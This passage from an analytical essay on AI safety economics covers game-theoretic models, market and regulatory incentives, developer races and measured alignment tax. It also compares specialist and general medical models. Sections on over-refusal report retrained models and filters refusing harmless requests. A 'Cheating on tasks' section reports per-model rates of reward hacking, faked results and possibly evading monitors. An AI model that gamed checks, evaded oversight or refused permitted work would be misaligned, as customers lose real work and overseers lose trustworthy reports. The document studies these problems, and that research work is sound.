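Restricting access avoids the problem directly. Mattsson and colleagues show this with a second game, in which treasure is in one of two places and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1; otherwise, each player gets 0.5. Without advice, both average 0.5. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender averages 0.75, but if it tells both players, each averages 0.5 again. Developers already give some of their most capable models to approved organisations first, and a hospital login similarly gives access to the nurse who asks about deadly combinations of medicines.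 An AI could also ask questions that a real victim could easily answer. An attacker may lie or behave well for a while, so such checks work only if the burden of pretending outweighs the benefit of the advice.

Restricting scope helps only if the defender and the attacker need different information. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. The facts help only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. An AI that reveals everything leaves both players with an average of 0.5, the same as no advice. An AI that reveals only the facts useful to the defender raises the defender's average to 0.75 and gives the attacker nothing to use. Claude gave a partial answer of this type to the coworker question when the researchers asked for advice that would help only a sincere person. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague.

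The treasure game has no such answer, because the same fact helps both players. A narrow product can have the same problem. If criminals could send test payments to a bank's fraud scorer and read the scores, they would learn which purchases on stolen cards would get through. The bank therefore has to keep the scores private, even though the scorer does only one thing.

A fixed limit on an AI's scope can also protect people by preventing others from drawing conclusions from its silence. Suppose half of all companies have strong defences and half have weak ones, and attackers cannot tell them apart. In one of the paper's games, attackers then choose a minor attack, which leaves either kind of company with a payoff of 2. Now add an AI that can prove how strong a company is and always acts in that company's interest. It proves that the strong companies are strong, so attackers leave them alone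 and they get a payoff of 3. Attackers infer that every other company is weak and launch major attacks, which leave those companies with a payoff of −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5 even though the AI made no mistake. If everyone knew that the AI could not discuss the subject, attackers would learn nothing from its silence.

Mattsson and colleagues expect markets to resist deliberately limited advice because honest users lose something too. Whether profit works against safety in this way depends on who bears the losses when an AI causes harm.

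### Safety as a way to cut costs

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a case where harm costs the seller money. Competing firms, such as travel agencies, build customer-service chatbots on a general language model rented from one provider. Each chatbot has a limited purpose, though the model beneath it does not. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the mistake damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine.

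The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data.
4. Each firm decides how much to sell.

At every step, companies look ahead to later steps and maximise their own profit. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot. Perfect training would bring the cost down to *a*. The rest is the cost of accidents, which starts at *b* and falls as *n* grows, faster if *β* is larger. If *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.10, *β* is 0.5 and data is counted in multiples of the starting amount, the unit cost is 0.40 at first, 0.35 with four times the data and 0.325 with 16 times. The provider's data counts for less than the firm's own because it is less specific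 to the firm's work.

For the last step, Tsoy uses Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose quantities and prices adjust until everything sells. Substitutability, *γ*, runs from near 0 for products that hardly compete to near 1 for almost identical ones. With two firms, each firm's price is 1 minus its own quantity minus *γ* times its rival's. If *c*₁ is a firm's effective unit cost, including what it pays for each use of the model, and *c*₂ is its rival's, the firm sells

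*q*₁ = (2 − *γ* − 2*c*₁ + *γc*₂) / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*))

and its profit per unit of market size is *q*₁². Let *γ* be 0.5. With both costs at 0.40, each firm sells 0.24 and earns 0.0576. The table gives one firm's profit, before it pays for any safety training that brings its cost down to 0.35.

| | Rival's cost is 0.40 | Rival's cost is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost is 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.0544 |
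| Firm's cost is 0.35 | 0.0711 | 0.0676 |

A firm that trains alone gains 0.0135, partly by taking sales from its rival, whose profit falls by 0.0032. If both train, each gains 0.0100. If the training costs 0.012, each firm does better by training whatever its rival does, because training adds 0.0135 if the rival does not train and 0.0132 if it does (a gain of 0.0100 instead of a loss of 0.0032). So both train, and each ends up with a profit of 0.0556, less than the 0.0576 it started with. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

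The firms have not necessarily invested too much for everyone else. When both cut their costs by 0.05, their prices fall by 0.03, so customers receive much of the saving, as they did when Porter's printers bought faster presses. With the figures above, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms hold about 21% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit, but about 17% less than would maximise the combined benefit to companies and customers. That is before counting harm to customers from accidents. If many firms sell very similar products, they can exceed this higher level too.

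More competitors don't necessarily make products safer either. Each additional firm leaves the others with a smaller share of the market over which to spread the cost of training. In the same example, going from two firms to four reduces each firm's safety data by about 16%.

The provider's safety training helps every firm that rents the model, which is another economy of scope, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. For example, suppose extra training costs 20 and is worth 3 to each of ten firms. The firms would gain 30 in total, but if the provider can bargain for only half of this, it would receive 15 and so does not do the training. The firms would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because when the firms leave all safety training to the provider, their rivalry can raise what they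 will pay for it and offset the provider's weak incentive.

Safety is profitable here largely because of two assumptions. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, reasoning that the companies have already settled the balance between the two in *a* and that extra data only helps them reach it more exactly. The result is therefore not evidence that safety and usefulness don't conflict. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic harm and considers only common errors that become rarer with more data. Both assumptions are reasonable for a travel chatbot, and they make this a good account of why a firm would pay for product safety. They are much less reasonable for a general model that could help someone make a weapon.

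### When weak regulation backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that setting a minimum level of safety for each product, but not for the general-purpose AI it is built on, can make products less safe. In their model, a developer brings a general-purpose AI to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for one field and may make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

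Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just below its current level, the developer can add nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist supply all 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to that minimum, so a badly chosen one could lower safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both receive some.

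Regulating both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both could have made this extra profit without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Regulation lets each company rely on the other, which may be one reason some companies ask for it.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms or for the provider does not backfire. It never lowers total safety investment, although a very strict one may make firms give up the AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simplified costs and lack of direct competition between specialists. It is therefore uncertain how often a weak standard would backfire in a real market. The possibility still matters for bounded products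 built on general models, because a rule that covers only the product lets the company that makes the model leave safety to someone else.

### Harm to outsiders and the race between developers

Both of these supply chains reward safety because somebody in them loses money when the AI is unsafe. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that many harms from AI are externalities, such as the distress people suffer when others use AI to make intimate images of them without consent. Firms have less reason to prevent these harms, especially when they are spread over many people, come late or are hard to trace.

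In Tsoy's formula, the accident cost *b* includes only what the firm pays. Suppose accidents initially cost the firm 0.10 per unit sold and strangers another 0.10. The firm ignores the strangers' losses when it trains. If the law made it pay for those losses, and training could prevent them as well as it prevents the firm's own, the firm would collect about 59% more safety data.

Who pays within the supply chain matters less. Tsoy shows that if a law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability raises investment in safety if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, new liability mainly makes the whole business smaller and less able to pay for training. Bengio and colleagues add that courts may struggle to assign liability at all, because a model's developer, the maker of an application and the user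 can all contribute to the same harm.

Competition can make this worse. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. In Tsoy's model, firms compete by becoming safer because accidents raise their costs. But when faster releases attract customers and others bear the harm, competition discourages safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), adds the catastrophic risk that Tsoy leaves out. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back for their own sake when it is high. Between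 these levels, either outcome is possible.

Holding back is more profitable than racing only if the risk is surprisingly large. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both hold back to keep pace with safety. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, holding back is then more profitable only if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than about 5% a year. At 4%, the two firms would still earn more on average by racing, although everyone else would bear the risk too. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and say that firms that cared about losses to society would find it easier to hold back. Secrecy makes holding back harder, because a firm that hides its newest AI can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

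Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers race. Each of *N* developers counts only its share of the added risk, and each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. A rule covering all developers would delay AI by another month if the delay reduced total risk by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which companies discount later profits. A developer acting alone would wait only if the reduction were at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *κ* measures how much a month's lead helps to win and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers and Gan's figures, the threshold is 0.0025 under the common rule and about 0.083 for a single developer, about 33 times as high.

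In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* to make developers race at that speed. The prize accounts for 39% to 91% of the difference in risk, depending on whether one removes it from the calculation before or after the other cause.

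In this scenario, developers that spend more on safety also race faster, which offsets some of the benefit. If every developer raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that slows everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

Neither of these models includes bounded products. A company that trains its own fraud scorer is outside this race and does not add to the risk from the most advanced general systems. A company that rents its underlying AI system from one of the racing developers is also outside the race, but its fees help fund it.

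## Experiments that measure what safety costs a model

Tsoy assumed that safety training never makes an AI less useful, and Young left others to measure how far safety conflicts with each skill. Many researchers have measured this conflict directly in language models. Most test a model on harmful requests and ordinary tasks, train it to be safer, then repeat both tests and call any drop in the ordinary-task scores the alignment tax.

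Only the training changes between the two rounds of tests, so the design shows only what one method did to one model. The ordinary tasks are mostly exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so they only roughly indicate what customers would pay for. The harmful requests are mostly for help with things like crime, abuse or dangerous substances, so the results concern safety against misuse and provide little evidence about whether a system would pursue aims of its own.

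### Early results

InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was an early test of training on human ratings. People compared the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI then trained the language model to write answers that the second model scored highly. Young notes that OpenAI documented only "minimal regressions" on standard language tests. The same year, Anthropic reported that similar training made its small models worse at standard tests but its larger ones slightly better. This gave some hope that the loss in performance would disappear as models grew.

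Lin and colleagues (2024) measured a range of trade-offs instead of a single before-and-after pair. The skills that suffered included translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The best remedy they found was simply to average the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, from before and after the training. If a weight was 4 before and 6 after, an equal mix uses 5. Changing the proportions produces a series of models, from the most capable to the best aligned, without further training. Using different proportions in different layers of the model improved the trade-off further, though some loss remained.

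These early studies trained models to be helpful and harmless at once, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training on performance. They also came before models that reason at length, in which researchers have measured much larger losses in performance.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, going through the set five times. They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every answer is the same kind of short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which other researchers had made, the answers contain long reasoning about the question.

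They then asked each version 1,000 new harmful questions, and a separate model judged whether the answers were harmful. They tested reasoning with a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a set of mathematics problems (MATH500). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
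|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model 8 points less accurate than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. The training that improved the model's reasoning had also made it less safe, raising its rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%.

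Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only the science questions. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by just 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, but harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. With the other model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the score by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO got worse on both measures, at least some of the measured drop in scores came from a poor match between the method and the model.

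Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Neither set of training examples included ordinary problems to help the model keep its reasoning ability, and a thousand short refusals may have taught it to stop thinking early. The SafeChain paper had reported that its examples improved some reasoning scores. The harm score is also crude because it counts every harmful answer equally. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for a Spanish swear word. After the SafeChain training, the model still offered vulgar words but no longer found the right one, so its answer became less accurate but no safer.

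The training took only 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain on eight high-end chips. Of Leike's three alignment taxes, lost performance was the one that mattered here.

Other researchers have since tried to reduce that loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. Another group found that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with the damage that DirectRefusal did. In November 2026, *SAVeR²* proposed teaching a model to reason about safety, then selecting examples of moderate difficulty, then rewarding answers that pass automatic checks.

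### Keeping safety changes away from other skills

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have reduced the performance lost to safety training to a few per cent or less in ordinary chat models. They change only parts of the model's calculations that other skills hardly use.

As a toy example of how this is possible, suppose a model calculates 3*x* + 2*y*, and *y* is always 0 when the subject is mathematics or programming. Changing the 2 to a 5 leaves all those answers the same but changes the response to a harmful request for which *y* isn't 0. In a real model, each layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights, *W*. If *K* contains the inputs that ordinary tasks produce and Δ is the change that safety training makes to the weights, the requirement is Δ*K* = 0, because then (*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* and the layer's output on those tasks stays the same.

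Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, built *K* from 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks. At every step of safety training, they removed the part of the change that would affect those samples. Ordinary tasks use almost every direction at least slightly, so the researchers treated the directions these tasks use very little as free to change.

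They tested the method on two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, small by current standards. For Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers on one set of requests fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 74.8 to 75.1. Most of the losses across seven general tests were under one point. The largest was in following instructions, where Llama 3 8B's score fell from 96.2 to 93.2. That model's score on olympiad problems fell only from 5.7 to 5.0, but this means it solved about an eighth fewer problems than before.

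Another method in the same comparison also reduced Qwen's harmful answers to 0.5%, but it halved the mathematics score, to 37.2. For the same model at the same level of safety, the measured alignment tax was either nothing or 38 points, depending on the training method. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the tax.

Niu and colleagues' method improved the trade-off between skills and safety but didn't remove it. When they used more samples of ordinary tasks to decide what to protect, the model kept more of its skills but became less safe, because safety training had fewer directions left to use. The protection also made each training step take 5% to 8% longer.

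*K* comes from the original model, so it may describe the model less well as training goes on. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* deals with this by periodically recalculating the protected directions from small sets of examples, each covering one skill such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheap form of training, has much the same effect without needing a list of skills to protect. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to each large table of weights. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full retraining can change 16.8 million weights independently, while LoRA, at the setting Mou and colleagues mostly used, adjusts only about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

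They trained three models on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, once with LoRA and once by full retraining. The table shows the share of disguised harmful requests that still succeeded and the largest drop in score on any of four general tests, as a percentage of the original score.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed: original | With LoRA | With full retraining | Largest loss with LoRA | Largest loss with full retraining |
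|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 1.4% (mathematics) | 15.2% (mathematics) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.8% (knowledge) | 82.9% (knowledge) |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 6.1% (knowledge) | 96.0% (mathematics) |

Full retraining reduced Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 9%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so forgetting alone can't explain the drop. Mou and colleagues read the retrained models' outputs and found that the models often refused harmless requests. These refusals probably account for much of the apparent loss of knowledge.

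LoRA had this advantage even though, in most layers, it changed the weights more than full retraining did. Its changes were in directions that the original model hardly used. On a scale where 0 means no overlap with the model's main directions, the LoRA changes typically scored below 0.1 and those from full retraining above 0.4. Mou and colleagues also used LoRA to train Llama on finance and on programming, and each reduced its general abilities more than the safety training did. A model adapted to one trade may therefore lose more general ability from the specialisation than from being made safe.

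Small losses can add up if a company repeats the training whenever it discovers a new kind of attack. Mou and colleagues simulated this with three rounds of LoRA training. After the third round, Llama's scores had fallen by 3.6% for conversation and 1.4% for knowledge, while the share of attacks that succeeded had fallen from 18.3% to 1.5%. But all the attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers adapt to each new defence.

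Mou and colleagues left reasoning models for later work, and Niu and colleagues tested only ordinary chat models, so their low figures don't contradict the large losses that Huang and colleagues found. The Mistral results also show that a method can cause small losses in two models and noticeably larger losses in a third of about the same size.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Mou and colleagues' overcautious models are an extreme case of a common problem. Developers have traditionally trained models to judge whether a request is harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. This leads to over-refusal and makes models easy to mislead with innocent wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full electrical details for setting off a firework charge from a distance, then refused when researchers asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words.

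*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Each answer to a safety-related request gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that full instructions for something dangerous score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0.1. General advice without the dangerous details scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest, so the model learns to give the general advice. Explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative also counts as helpful.

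The OpenAI team trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. The version with the new training was safer on dual-use requests, which have both honest and harmful uses. It was about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

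The scoring makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. A bare refusal gets 1 and a refusal with some safety advice gets 2, so a model can gain a point on malicious requests without doing anything the user wanted. The graders also scored helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe. For example, o3's full answer would have been useful to someone who sets off fireworks for a living, but it counts as unsafe and is left out of the helpfulness average. GPT-5 withholds the numbers and recommends safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead. This leaves the professional worse off, but the average doesn't include that loss.

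A comparison by human reviewers avoids this problem, because the reviewers judged helpfulness whether or not the answers were safe. They saw both versions' answers to 2,000 requests, without knowing which version had written which. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. People's preferences are an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people also tend to like models that flatter them. Still, this is good evidence that safety held steady or improved while helpfulness clearly rose, though it comes from the company that developed the method.

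The new training also made the remaining mistakes milder. On requests related to dangerous biology, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the safety training may explain only part of the difference.

These results strongly support the claim that companies can often make a model both safer and more useful. But the old all-or-nothing refusals left much room to improve both. Losses like the professional's remain at the trade-off frontier, where more safety means less usefulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more limited change that keeps a model's decision to refuse but makes the refusal more informative. That would help someone who needs to know why the model refused, but someone whose harmless request the model misunderstood would still get no answer.

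### The cost of filters

Companies can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those on subjects such as chemical weapons. The filter doesn't reduce the model's skills, but it wrongly blocks some harmless requests and requires extra computing.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its filters increased refusals of ordinary requests to Claude by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 in a million, and the computing needed by 23.7%. In early 2026, it reported that a successor refused 0.05% of such requests, or 500 in a million, and needed much less computing. Engineers can therefore quickly reduce the refusals and computing that a filter adds.

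A filter that wrongly refuses an average of 0.05% of requests can still refuse a much larger share of some customers' requests. Suppose biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all the wrong refusals. Then the filter blocks 5% of their harmless requests and none of anyone else's. A travel company could use the same filter and never notice it, while a company that sells an AI assistant for laboratories might lose customers.

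Safeguards that barely reduce a model's usefulness may also be incomplete. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests leading models for 17 kinds of problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in these tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A company's figures for wrong refusals are meaningful only alongside evidence of how much misuse the filter stops.

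### When a safety score misleads

All these experiments need a reliable measure of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show how easily the measure can fail when training changes what a model is able to say. They trained each of four small models separately on several tasks, including school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. Then they asked every version 1,840 harmful questions and used an automatic judge to decide which answers were unsafe.

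One task trained the models to answer science questions with a single letter. Afterwards, the judge marked 49% of one model's answers to the harmful questions as unsafe, up from 27%, and 36% of another's, up from 7%. The researchers read the answers and found that many were incoherent and often just a single letter, which would not help anyone commit a crime. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the judge misclassified this as a loss of safety.

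The error could also go the other way. A judge may well call a model safe if it has become too confused to explain how to commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether the answers make sense whenever researchers measure safety. They also suggest rewriting the harmful questions in the format the model will receive in use.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, the result can depend on which questions it is asked. A Llama model that the team had trained on school mathematics gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of questions and more on another. The result also depends on whether "safe" means refusing requests or avoiding harm. Models often complied with a request but gave an answer that the judge rated harmless, so they did worse on a test of refusal than on a test of harm.

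Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret because many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found this after combining each model's scores on common ability tests into one measure of capability. A more capable model is better at avoiding popular misconceptions, for example, so it does better on a test of truthfulness even if nobody has worked on its safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, a more capable model gets a worse safety score. When safety and capability scores rise together across a company's models, the reason may be that the tests measure the same thing, not that safety and capability support each other.

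### Cheating on tasks

An AI agent can cheat by finding a hidden answer key or faking a result. Developers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Reward hacking makes the agent less useful, because the customer doesn't get the work. It is also a small failure of control safety, because the agent has pursued something its operator didn't want.

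In December 2026, Gray Swan published the rates at which AI models cheated across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies also sell some of the leading general agents, so honest behaviour is at least compatible with commercial success.

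The rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan's rate for the same model was 4.1%. The next-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%, and Grok's was 78%.

A company's models can do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate that Fakti.bg lists.

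Cheating can also make an experiment show an alignment tax when customers have lost nothing. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly and fakes another 10 well enough to fool the test, so it scores 70. If better training stops the faking, the score falls to 60, and the standard before-and-after comparison shows a tax of 10 points. But customers still get the same 60 pieces of real work, and they no longer have to find the 10 fakes.

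A developer may nevertheless be slow to fix the problem. Much recent progress in AI has come from rewarding models for results that a program can check, which rewards convincing fakes as well as real work. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that models may also learn to evade the systems that monitor them. Customers won't complain about fakes they can't recognise, so the harm to usefulness may not reduce the developer's sales. Some remedies cost little, though, and Mazeika said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively.

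### What the costs mean for bounded products

An ordinary chat model can now refuse clearly harmful requests with fairly little loss of performance on other tasks, often under 2%. Better refusals and well-designed filters also reduce the model's usefulness only slightly for most users. The losses are larger when developers try to eliminate the last few per cent of harmful answers, when a model has to reason at length, or when honest users need the same details as criminals. Apart from the cheating rates, these experiments provide almost no evidence on losses from control safety.

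Few of these experiments involve anything like a product built for a limited purpose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues came closest by training models for single tasks. They also tried SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after its original alignment training to find the direction of that change. When later training for a task moves the weights too far from this direction, SafeLoRA projects the change back towards it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy on the task, then the percentage of harmful answers. The researchers chose one version of SafeLoRA for accuracy and another for safety.

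| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

With the larger Llama model, SafeLoRA cut harmful answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The safest version gave only slightly fewer harmful answers and lost another 18 points of accuracy. The smaller Qwen model improved in both safety and accuracy, while the larger one got worse in both. A company that adapts a model to one task therefore has to test its own product to find out how much making it safer will reduce accuracy, if at all.

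These models could still receive any question and write any answer. A real product for answering multiple-choice questions could reject every output except the permitted letters, so even without safety training it couldn't write out instructions for a crime. The experiments also count losses that don't matter for a bounded product. When Mou and colleagues made the Mistral model safer with LoRA, it lost 5% to 6% in conversation and general knowledge, but its mathematics score rose from 10.0 to 12.6. A product that only solved equations would have lost nothing. Average losses for general models therefore probably overstate what such a product would lose, though perhaps not what a product that gives advice on chemistry would lose.

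## Specialised and general systems tested on the same tasks

Making a bounded product safe may barely reduce its performance, but limiting its scope could make it worse at its job. The direct way to test this is to give a specialised system and a general one the same tasks. Researchers have done this many times in medicine, with conflicting results.

Specialised and general systems tested on the same tasks differ in size, age, training data and access to search as well as in scope, so a better score for one doesn't show that its scope was the reason. If the specialised product runs on a general model, the test mostly measures what the product's maker added to that model.

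### Early medical models

In 2023, small models trained on the right data could beat much larger general ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes models trained from scratch on hospital notes. One with 345 million weights did substantially better on clinical text than general models given only instructions and a few examples. Few developers have access to such notes, so part of the advantage came from private data.

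*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4, a general model, beat Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialised medical model, by a large margin on medical exams. The researchers improved their prompts and gave GPT-4 no medical training. Their prompting techniques also worked for law and accounting exams.

*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) helps to separate the effect of specialisation from that of model size. Models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights with extra medical training reasoned better about clinical questions than general Llama 2 models of the same sizes. GPT-4 beat all of them, so its other advantages outweighed the medical training. However, GPT-4 scored 71.3 at picking out the names of diseases in a text, while the best system built for that task scored 90.0. Specialisation helped most clearly on this task, which is much narrower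 than the whole profession a medical model has to cover.

### General models ahead on medical benchmarks

The dispute intensified on 12 June 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, by Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They tested two products that answer doctors' questions, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. One test used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), and another used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that awards points for things an answer should contain. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

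| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on the exam. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but a panel of three AI models graded the answers. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers also objected that general models had trained on the answers to these public questions.

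In response, the researchers added 100 real questions that doctors had asked language models. Three doctors from a panel of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better, both on average and on most individual questions. The two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that appears above Google's search results.

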